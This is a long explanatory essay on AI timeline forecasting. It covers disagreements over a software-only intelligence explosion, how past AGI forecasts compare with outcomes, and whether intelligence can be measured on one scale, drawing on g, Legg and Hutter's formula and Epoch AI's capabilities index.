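Erdil said the disagreement was over the software-only singularity. In this scenario, computing power and the supply of real-world data stay fixed, but AIs find ways to use both more efficiently. This would produce better AIs, which would find further improvements. Kokotajlo thinks this loop will probably produce a lot of progress. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak for much confidence that it will produce, for example, ten years of progress in six months before it peters out.

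Kokotajlo and Erdil could therefore agree on when AI research will be automated and still disagree about 2029. Kokotajlo thought AI research was slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027. Suppose both men gave full automation a 75% chance of happening in time. If Kokotajlo then gave the loop a 70% chance of running far enough and Erdil gave it 25%, their overall probabilities would be 53% and 19%. These inputs are invented, but they reproduce the two men's actual answers.

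The loop depends on whether more and better researchers can make up for a lack of computing power. Economists often describe such trade-offs with this formula, here with equal weights:

pace of progress = (½ *L*^*ρ* + ½ *C*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

*L* is research labor and *C* is computing power, both relative to today. The number *ρ* measures how well one replaces the other. When *ρ* is zero, the formula becomes the square root of *L* × *C*, much like Tadepalli's formula, and enough labor can produce any speed. When *ρ* is below zero, a fixed *C* limits the speed, however much labor is added. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through the case where *ρ* is −0.2 and even unlimited labor would make progress only about 30 times as fast. The table shows how much more labor each speed would take if computing power stayed the same.

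| Pace of progress | *ρ* = 0 | *ρ* = −0.2 | *ρ* = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times today's | 9 times the labor | 12 times | 42 times |
| 10 times | 100 times | About 800 times | Impossible |
| 20 times | 400 times | About 110,000 times | Impossible |
| Ceiling | None | 32 times | 4 times |

Ten years of progress in six months means 20 times today's pace. A small change in *ρ* can turn that pace from difficult to practically unreachable, but a threefold speed-up remains possible in every column. In a separate analysis, Forethought reaches a similar middle position, giving about a 60% chance that a software-only intelligence explosion would fit more than three years of progress into one year, but only about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten.

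The formula leaves out factors that could support either man's argument. The AI researchers would themselves use computing power, leaving less for their experiments. But Kokotajlo expects weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data to disappear once progress accelerates, and AIs that learned more from each experiment would in effect have more computing power. No one has yet observed an automated research team, so the value of *ρ* for one is a guess.

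For the coming year, Erdil predicted AI that could beat any video game on Steam, the online game store, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo could accept this and still expect superintelligence in the same year. If a company automates its research in 2027 but its progress only doubles, Kokotajlo will have been right about when automation would happen, and Erdil will have been right that it wouldn't speed up progress as much as Kokotajlo expected.

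## How earlier forecasts have turned out

Erdil's and Kokotajlo's forecasts can't be checked for a few years yet, but the dates of many older forecasts have passed. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work that people can do. That is roughly a prediction of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 1985, but the best chess programs still lost to grandmasters that year.

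Simon's colleagues were more careful. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) collects earlier polls of experts. In 1972 the British AI pioneer Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists how long it would take computers to show adult human intelligence. Of these, 1% chose ten years, 17% chose twenty, 19% chose fifty and 25% chose more than fifty. (The published shares total only 62%.) At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI, 41% of the 123 people who voted said machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would.

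Some early forecasts gave dates that were too late. In 2009, 21 people at a conference on AGI, who presumably took the idea more seriously than most, estimated a 50% chance that AI would pass a Turing test by 2040. GPT-4.5 passed a version of the test in 2025.

Müller and Bostrom ran a poll in 2012 and 2013 and got 170 replies. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2040 machines could do most human professions as well as a typical person. They also repeat an old observation that experts put human-level AI about 25 years away, whatever the year. Their own result, 27 years, fits this pattern, but the pattern has not held since. Portfolio points out that in the AI Impacts surveys, the wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024.

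### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, tried to calculate a date for AGI instead of asking for opinions. Training GPT-3, the most advanced model of the time, had taken about 10^23 arithmetic operations. Cotra made five guesses, called "biological anchors", at how many operations training an AGI would take. One assumed that an AGI needs about as much computing capacity as a human brain. She combined the guesses in a weighted average, then projected how fast the supply of computation would grow, counting both extra computing power and better algorithms, which get more out of each operation. In her projection, supply met the requirement in the 2050s.

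Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's forecast with later data. She was close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper, but her estimate of algorithmic progress was far too low. She expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, while Epoch AI later estimated that their efficiency roughly triples each year, an increase of about 200%.

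Cotra's main source was a study by Hernandez and Brown of six image-recognition models built between 2012 and 2019. The computing needed to match the 2012 model halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year. Cotra adjusted this downward, partly because researchers can tune their methods to a well-defined test but can't tune them to an AGI nobody has built. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on old, easy ones, where researchers have already found the simple gains.

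| Source of the rate | Gain per year | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption | 30% | 14-fold |
| Hernandez and Brown, unadjusted | 68% | 180-fold |
| Epoch AI's later figure | 200% | 59,000-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, Cotra's adjustment accounts for just under a third of the ten-year error, and the study accounts for the rest. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspects that social pressure had more or less fixed the answer in advance, and that with a better figure for algorithms Cotra would have changed some other input to keep the date respectable. This breakdown of the error mostly supports the reply that she had hardly any other data on algorithms to use. Still, when Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, she attributed the change mainly to further thought and discussion rather than to events, so the method evidently left a good deal of room for judgment.

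So far, only the input to the forecast has proved wrong. Astral Codex Ten calls a date in the 2050s implausible because most people in the debate now expect one between the late 2020s and the 2040s, but that only compares one forecast with others. The median expert forecast in LEAP still implies a 50% chance by about 2057.

### The forecasts of 2024 and 2025

More recent forecasters have mostly underestimated the pace of progress. In October, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of progress with forecasts from various groups, including those Todd made as a member of LEAP's panel.

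| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | About 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Passed in April 2026 |
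| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd expected higher scores than most of the panel did on both FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, so the typical forecaster missed by more than the table shows.

The mathematics forecast was 28 years too late. AI Impacts had asked researchers about an unsolved problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. OpenAI's agents solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations less than two years later. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, expecting a wider gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new insights. In 2025 LEAP's experts gave AI only a 60% chance of substantially helping with a Millennium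 problem by 2040. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who expected such progress. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

At least one forecaster was too early. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium problem in 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection of forecasts and their outcomes. The usual scoring rule squares the gap between the probability and what happened, so McLau loses 0.36 points on that question, while someone who said 1% loses almost nothing. But McLau was wrong about the date by nine months, while someone who said 1% because they expected the result in 2054 was wrong by decades. Scoring forecasts on a single deadline can therefore favor the forecaster whose expected date was further off.

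Todd gives two reasons for underestimating the pace of progress. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so Todd often picked a number halfway between the fast and slow trends. Todd also misjudged the shape of the curve. When a benchmark score rises from 2% to 4%, someone thinking in percentage points expects 6% next. But if the score is doubling, the next results are 8% and 16%, and the rise slows only when few problems are left.

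Forecasters have often underestimated AI progress, but not always. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores 421 people who answered a survey around the end of 2024. Most were early in their careers, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also nearly right about a set of open-ended machine-learning problems, too low on computer use and cybersecurity, and too high on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software repairs (88% against an actual 81%).

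The same people badly underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion a year, but the total was $30.4 billion. The survey's outdated starting figure explains only part of the error, because many assumed revenue would double or triple, and tripling the correct figure gives only about $19 billion. One participant, writing for the blog Planned Obsolescence, had also guessed somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue, the opposite of what people usually accuse AI forecasters of.

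### Superforecasters, researchers and company leaders

In Todd's comparison, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters may have caught up with the experts since. In spring 2026, LEAP asked what the longest 80% time horizon would be at the end of the year. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.5 hours for superforecasters, 3.4 for experts and 3 for the public. All three were too low, as METR published a result of about four hours for Mythos Preview on May 8, three days before the survey closed.

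Todd advises assuming that whatever company leaders say will happen in six months will happen in six to eighteen. Tripling a six-month forecast adds only a year, but tripling an AGI forecast can add several. If Hassabis's "two to three years" from October 2026 could also stretch threefold, the range would run from late 2028 to 2035. Nobody knows whether the same factor applies to longer forecasts.

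Some AI leaders' forecasts have been more than slightly wrong. In 2024 Elon Musk said AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the following year. In 2025 he said that digital superintelligence, which he defined as AI "smarter than any human at anything", might arrive that year and would arrive in 2026 "for sure". With less than a month of 2026 left, the best models still fail at some things that nearly everyone can do. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, which *2025 in AI predictions* marks as false in any sense that matters. Anthropic's more important forecast is almost due. The same month, it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, as Redwood Research reports. AI has perhaps reached Nobel-level ability in mathematics, but the forecast requires that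 ability in most disciplines and also requires AI to work on its own for days or weeks.

Most of the forecasts that *2025 in AI predictions* evaluates were too optimistic about AI, which seems to contradict Todd. But the collection consists of striking statements that people chose to make, and people who expect little to happen in the next year seldom make such statements. Everyone on LEAP's panel answers the same questions, so its results are better evidence of what informed people generally believed.

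### How the AI 2027 group grades itself

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors filled *AI 2027* with specific predictions partly so that they could check them. For each numerical prediction, they estimate how fast reality is moving compared with the scenario. In February, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's. By August, Lifland and colleagues put it at 70–90%, and used 75% as their working figure.

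The overall grade depends on how the group averages the predictions. In February the average over categories of prediction was between 58% and 66%, but the average over individual predictions was 75% and their median was 84%. The group preferred to average over categories because seven of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power. In August it also dropped some expired predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. One of those was a clear miss: the scenario predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best real model reached 74.5%. Dropping a bad miss improves the grade, although the group also dropped some predictions about computing power, most of which had been on schedule. The rise from 65% to 75% is therefore weak evidence that progress sped up.

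The scenario underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn. It predicted $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion, according to Todd. It overestimated progress on security. Its fictional company could by then keep out criminal hackers and disloyal insiders, while the group judges that Anthropic and OpenAI are not yet secure against current AI agents. It also expected China to have merged its AI projects into one by then, which apparently hasn't happened. Its largest numerical error was overestimating public concern. The 421 forecasters had made the same mistake, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, when the figure was about 0.6%.

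To turn the pace into a date, the group lengthens the rest of the scenario. Its figures imply that AI takes over coding about 20 months after the start in April 2025. At a pace of 75%, this takes 27 months, which puts the Automated Coder (AC) in mid-2027. At 60%, it takes 33 months, which puts it in early 2028. The method assumes that every part of the scenario slips by the same proportion. That assumption looked doubtful by November, because the amount by which AI speeds up research had moved ahead of schedule after lagging behind most other measures in both gradings.

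### How the forecasters changed their minds

The AI Futures Project has also published its authors' past medians for AGI, by which it means Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
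| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's 2018 figure is a guess based on a forecast of 30% by 2040, and the April 2026 row is calculated from the group's statement that both medians moved about a year and a half earlier. In 2025 Kokotajlo's date moved later, first because he became convinced that AI would need more time to get from high benchmark scores to automating real work, and then because events were unfolding more slowly than in the scenario. In 2026 it moved earlier again, with his median for AC going from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April and, as Lifland and colleagues report, to November 2027 in August.

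AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the April change. New models had kept to the faster trend in time horizons, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an AC would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months, so a third of the change came from his opinion of a new model rather than from faster growth in horizons.

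News coverage exaggerated how much Kokotajlo delayed his forecast in 2025 by comparing a most likely year with something closer to a median. *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), a story in Inc magazine, said he had moved his forecast for superintelligence from 2027 to 2034. His median for AGI had moved only from 2028 to the end of 2030. Three months after the headlines, he moved his forecast most of the way back.

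Forecasters can revise often, but the direction of each revision should be hard to predict, because someone who can tell which way their next revision will go should make it now. Kokotajlo's revisions have gone both ways since 2025. Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, which suggests that he was reacting too slowly. The AI Futures Project recounts that he initially assumed people drawn to AI safety were biased towards early dates. In July 2022 he wrote that he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, and he moved his median ten years earlier. The date for HLMI given by researchers in the AI Impacts surveys has also moved earlier in every round.

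### Whether a good record supports a long forecast

Todd greatly underestimated AI performance on FrontierMath but, like most other forecasters, correctly expected most of the economy to carry on as normal. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, the essayist Hanania distinguishes the prediction that AI will improve very fast from the prediction that it will transform the world. The first has clearly been right, which makes the lack of disruption more puzzling to Hanania.

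In 2016 Hinton predicted that computers would read medical scans better than people within five years and that radiologists would no longer be needed. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes him explaining that the profession is still growing because hospitals order more scans when AI makes them cheaper to read. Hinton had also based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who disliked people and did nothing but interpret scans. He still thinks AI is replacing scan interpretation, so his larger mistake was about what else the job involved.

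The bias in past forecasts has changed direction, so forecasters can't simply correct for it. In an earlier tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, according to Open Philanthropy, forecasters underestimated benchmark results and somewhat overestimated economic indicators. Forecasts for 2025 were roughly right about benchmarks and far too low on revenue. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* found that the 2016 researcher survey looked "just right" across all 32 of its specific milestones taken together, even though its date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 19 years later than the latest round's.

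Accuracy on short-term forecasts is also weak evidence of who is right about AGI. Among the 421 forecasters, those who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later did about equally well on 2025. Lifland's and Erdil's AGI forecasts have differed by many years, mainly because they disagree about what benchmarks mean for real work, so a benchmark result that both expected can't settle their disagreement. Someone who expects AGI in 2045 may also expect rapid progress until 2028 and a long stall afterwards. Simon's forecast would have passed an early check too, because in 1967, two years after he made it, a computer won a tournament chess game against a person for the first time.

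The misses in Todd's review are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because many of them probably have the same cause. FrontierMath, programming contests and METR's tasks all have answers that a computer can check, as do proofs written in a suitable formal language. Forecasters who underestimated how well training on checkable problems would work would have been too low on all of them. SWE-bench Verified is an exception, since its answers are easy to check but forecasters still expected too much progress.

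Forecasting questions have the same bias. Their writers need outcomes that everyone will accept a year or two later, and benchmark scores provide them. Hardly anyone has registered a forecast of how well AI will manage a team or judge which research idea is worth a year's work, because there is no agreed way to score the answer.

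## Intelligence as a single quantity

Many forecasts of human-level AI rely on the same chart, which plots ability against time as a rising curve that crosses a horizontal line for human ability and keeps going. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom describing such a curve in 2014. Bostrom placed the AI of the time far below people "on any reasonable metric of general intellectual ability". In his description, AI might later match a person, then all of humanity combined, and eventually far surpass both.

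The chart makes sense only if intelligence is a single quantity that a system can have more or less of, a view called the single-scale account. On this view, any two systems can be ranked, however differently they work. The vertical axis must also have equal intervals, or the shape of the curve means nothing, and people's scores must be close enough together for a single line to represent them all.

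In 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, drew this chart with real data by adding people's test scores to a scale for AI models. It found that the best models passed average people on technical and scientific tests in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and experts in their own fields in 2025. The lab extended the trend and expected models to reach the level of the very best people by October 2027. It warns that a model can match experts on a test without being able to do their jobs.

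### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) reports that the pattern holds for reasoning, language, spatial thinking and much else. Spearman called the common element *g*, for general intelligence.

To estimate *g*, psychologists look for the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between people. Suppose a large group takes ten tests, and every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.4. The best weighted sum then accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.4) / 10, or 46%, of the variation. If the tests had nothing in common, it would account for only 10%. For real sets of tests, the figure is usually between 40% and 60%.

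IQ tests, which estimate *g*, are among the most reliable in psychology and predict school results well. But *g* leaves about half the variation unexplained, so a person with an average *g* can still be an exceptional musician. Many psychologists now picture a hierarchy, with *g* at the top and more specialized abilities below it.

The correlations also don't prove that people have a single underlying ability. If the mind consisted of ten unrelated abilities and each test drew equally on six of them, two tests would share 3.6 abilities on average, and their scores would have a correlation of about 0.6. A psychologist would then find a strong general factor in the scores even though there was no general ability.

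All this evidence comes from one species, which is the bigger problem for forecasts of AI. Human brains develop in broadly the same way, so a person's score on number puzzles helps predict how well they do many other things. Legg and Hutter imagine a computer with separate programs for number sequences, shape patterns and verbal analogies. It might get a respectable IQ score but be nearly useless at anything else. Only tests of machines can show whether abilities are correlated in them too.

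### Legg and Hutter's formula

Long before forecasting "Minimal AGI", Legg worked with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter on a definition of intelligence that would apply to any machine or animal. They collected definitions from psychologists and condensed them into one: intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned it into a formula:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) *V*(*π*, *μ*)

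| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *π* | The agent: any rule for choosing the next action from what has happened so far |
| *μ* | An environment, such as a game, that responds to each action with an observation and a reward |
| *V*(*π*, *μ*) | The total reward the agent can expect in that environment, between 0 and 1 |
| *K*(*μ*) | The environment's complexity: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it |
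| 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) | The environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity |
| Σ | The sum over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
| Υ | The agent's "universal intelligence" (the letter is a capital upsilon) |

There are infinitely many environments, so Legg and Hutter couldn't give them all equal weight. They gave simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A certain fourth-degree polynomial also fits the four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would be marked wrong on any intelligence test.

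A world with only two environments shows how the sum works. One is a switching game, in which an agent earns a reward whenever it does the opposite of what it did last time. The other is chess. Suppose the switching game takes 3 bits to describe and chess takes 8, though real descriptions would be much longer. The two agents are a chess computer that can do nothing else and a simple program that learns which actions earn rewards.

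| | Switching game | Chess | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1/8 | 1/256 | |
| Chess computer's expected reward | 0 | 0.9 | 0.0035 |
| Simple learner's expected reward | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1125 |

The simple learner scores 32 times as high. Legg and Hutter reach a similar conclusion about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion. By their measure, it is less intelligent than a very basic learning program because it can't adapt to anything but chess.

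However, the length of a program depends on the language it is written in, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. A language might have a short built-in command for chess and need a long program for the switching game. If the two complexities swap, the scores swap too, and the chess computer is rated 32 times as intelligent as the other agent, even though neither agent has changed.

Mathematicians can often ignore the choice of programming language, because translating from one to another adds at most a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters in a long program. In Legg and Hutter's measure, the bits are in an exponent, so five extra bits divide a weight by 32. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the reference machine can change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple.

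Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that for any agent a computer can run, including one that does nothing, some reference machine gives it nearly the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's 2007 measure of intelligence. One of their constructions puts almost all the weight on an environment where the first action leads either to "heaven", with full reward forever, or to "hell", with none. An agent that starts with the right action scores above 0.999, and any other agent scores below 0.001. Even AIXI, the theoretically perfect agent that inspired the measure, scores near zero if its first action is wrong. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

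No one has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine, though a defender could reply that nobody would choose one this contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that it is unnatural. Sensible machines also produce odd weights. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the score depends almost completely on those at or below 100 bits. That is about as much information as a dozen typed characters, which leaves little room to describe a task as complex as running a hospital. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor altogether, because the principle may be good advice on what to believe, but it doesn't obviously follow that success in simple situations should count for more.

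The formula also doesn't specify what score would count as human-level. Υ can only be approximated, because no computer can calculate *K* exactly. Legg and Hutter also suspected that people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialized for human senses. Legg uses a different test in his own forecast.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define general intelligence in almost the same words as Legg and Hutter, as success with many goals in many environments. They disagree about combining those successes into a single score. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that any set of weights is arbitrary, and that every scoring system has an equally plausible alternative that gives very different results. The theorems about reference machines support this view. Legg and Hutter showed that a single scale is possible in principle, but only after someone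 has decided how much each task matters.

### How Epoch AI builds its index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) takes its weights from data. Its method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They wanted to compare models from different years, which is hard because models soon reach near-perfect scores on a benchmark and developers move on to a new one. They assumed that each model has one capability, *C*, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *α*:

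score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*))

The S-shaped function σ turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability *C* equals the benchmark's difficulty *D* scores 50%, and the slope *α* sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A computer then searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best fit all the known scores.

This lets Epoch AI compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and model X scores 50% on the easier one and 12% on the harder one. The harder benchmark is then 2 units more difficult. Model Y, tested only on the easier benchmark, scores 73%, and model Z, tested only on the harder one, scores 27%. Both are 1 unit above X, so they have the same capability even though their scores are 46 points apart.

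Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the current index uses Epoch AI's collection of 41 benchmarks and takes each model's best result on each one. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. These two values are a convention, so a score of 150 doesn't mean 15% more ability than 130. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* states that at launch the index had no human baseline and no score that stood for AGI.

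AI models have something very like a *g* factor. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single weighted sum captures about half of the variation in benchmark scores, much as *g* does for people's test scores. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations*, the median correlation between two benchmarks' rankings of models is 0.73. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind and almost as high, at 0.68, for benchmarks of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding.

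The ranking doesn't seem to depend much on Epoch AI's choice of benchmarks either. *Messier* (2026) ranked 74 models on a different set, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.84 with ECI's.

### Why the scores rise together

Part of the correlation between benchmark scores comes from models improving over time. Among children aged three to twelve, those with bigger feet tend to know more words, because both increase with age. Among ten-year-olds, the link would mostly disappear. Similarly, a model from 2025 beats one from 2019 on almost any benchmark, whether or not the benchmarks measure the same ability. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of model release dates tend to show higher correlations for this reason.

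Epoch AI also describes two possible worlds that would produce similar scores. In the "deep" world, one ability underlies performance on all tasks, so a company that improves it makes its model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each has to be improved separately, but companies work on all of them at once because customers want them all.

The difference matters for the claim that an AI good at AI research will soon be good at nearly everything else. In the deep world, much of a model's skill at research would carry over to law or accounting. In the contingent world, the company would have to pay for new training data in each field to make that progress.

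Epoch AI finds slight evidence for the contingent world in a second, much weaker pattern in the scores, which it calls "Claudiness". Anthropic's Claude models of 2024 and 2025 were unusually good at working as agents but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on coding, and the other skills hadn't fully improved along with it. Researchers disagree about how many patterns there are. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one study of language models found three underlying factors and another found only one.

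A better test would be to give models a very unusual task and see whether ECI predicted their scores. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for those models.

The result also depends on which benchmarks are included. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without changing the questions. Their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that people design benchmarks to separate the models available at the time, so the scale changes along with the models it is supposed to measure.

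Lewis mainly objects to the size of the steps on the scale. On every benchmark, the S-shaped function treats a rise from 50% to 73% as the same gain as a rise from 73% to 88%. Nothing in the data requires this, and other curves can fit about as well. Lewis compares ECI with IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 only because psychologists defined the scale that way. The order of the models is fairly reliable, but the distances between them depend on the curve chosen.

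Whether progress appears to accelerate can depend on the scale used to measure it. If every five ECI points double the time horizon, a steady rise in ECI is an exponential rise in the time horizon. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration also assumes that a point represents as much progress now as it did earlier. Even on a perfect scale, a change of pace is hard to detect. When Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected acceleration 38% of the time on average.

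### Where people fall on the scale

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's chart is the most direct test of whether one scale can measure both people and machines. The lab treated groups of people as if they were AI models and fitted the same equation to them. On the original scale, before Epoch AI changed the units, average people scored 0.55, skilled generalists 1.54, experts in their own field 2.54 and top performers 4.53. GPT-5 scored 2.81.

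The lab got this sensible order only after removing 8 of the 38 benchmarks. With all 38, average people ranked above both the generalists and the experts. The average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, on which models used to score poorly, so the equation counts those tests as difficult. On one test of visual physics, three volunteers all scored 100%. The generalists had mostly taken science exams, and on one of these, people with doctoral training in other fields scored only 22%.

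Missing data explains some of the problem. When the lab filled the gaps with estimated scores, most of the expert groups moved back above average people, though average people still ranked higher than they should have. But the equation gives each benchmark only one difficulty, even though different benchmarks are difficult for people and for models, and more data wouldn't change that. Someone who can solve a doctoral-level chemistry problem can almost certainly answer a common-sense question about where things are in a room, while a model may solve only the chemistry problem.

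The human lines also rest on very few scores. The line for top performers, which the lab expects AI to cross in October 2027, is based on two scores. A leading player scored 90% on a test of guessing where photographs were taken, and a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90% on a mathematics test. The lab's 95% interval for the crossing date, May 2027 to March 2028, is far too narrow for a line based on two people.

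### Realists and pluralists

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) argues that disputes like these stem from an assumption that researchers seldom state. Realists hold that intelligence is one real capacity, that scientists can discover it, and that they can rank systems by how much of it they have. Pluralists hold that there are many capacities, each tied to the setting in which it developed, and that they have no common measure. Realists regard *g* as a real feature of the mind, while pluralists regard it as a convenient summary of test scores.

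| Question | Realists | Pluralists |
|---|---|---|
| What should researchers build? | General-purpose models | Specialized models for particular tasks |
| How should they test them? | Combine many fields into one score | Test each ability separately, with no total |
| What does a failure mean? | More data, scale or engineering will fix it | The machine works in a fundamentally different way from people |
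| Which risks come first? | A superintelligence that people can't control | Harm in particular settings, such as biased software in courts |
| What should the law regulate? | How capable a system is | What people use it for, as in the EU's AI Act |

Oldenburg and colleagues present these as the ends of a spectrum. A researcher can believe in one underlying capacity and still test abilities separately, because nobody yet knows how to measure that capacity as a whole. Researchers' views of intelligence are even less closely tied to their views of risk, since a pluralist could reasonably fear a catastrophe from a system that was superhuman only at hacking.

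The realists' best reply to the objections is that a single number has predicted a good deal. IQ predicts school results. Ho and colleagues found that their equation explained, on average, 71% of the variation in scores for benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% for those with more than 40. Their capability score also explained 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 62% for the typical single benchmark, although nobody designed the score for that purpose. People also used thermometers long before they understood heat, and Lewis allows that a future theory might do for intelligence what thermodynamics did for temperature.

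Pluralists who reject any overall score have to explain why a model's coding score predicts its mathematics score so well. Oldenburg and colleagues point out another problem. If one can judge each system only in its own setting, then every species that has survived counts as intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes anything.

But good predictions don't show that the capacity is real. Separate abilities would produce the same correlations as long as companies kept improving all of them together, just as the imaginary mind with ten unrelated abilities produced a strong general factor. ECI has mostly predicted how language models will score on more tests of the kind that people write for them. It works well for that purpose, and a forecaster can use it without believing that the capacity is real. Using the curve to predict when models will reach a human level requires much stronger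 assumptions, because different things are hard for people and for models.

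## Intelligence as a profile of many abilities

On the profile account, a system has a separate score for each ability, such as reasoning, memory or vision, and no way of adding up the scores is uniquely correct. A system that beats another at everything is more intelligent. But if one is better at mathematics and the other at vision, then on this account there is no fact about which is more intelligent, only about which would do a particular job better.

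People sometimes confuse this view with the theory of multiple intelligences, which the psychologist Howard Gardner published in 1983. Gardner argued that people have several separate intelligences, including linguistic, musical, spatial and bodily ones. Many psychologists dispute the evidence for this, because several of these abilities are correlated with one another, which is the pattern behind the general factor *g*. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite Gardner in support of their view that intelligence has many dimensions, but their view doesn't depend on his theory. Even if all human abilities were strongly correlated, we would still have to decide how much a machine's skill at algebra should make up for its poor eyesight.

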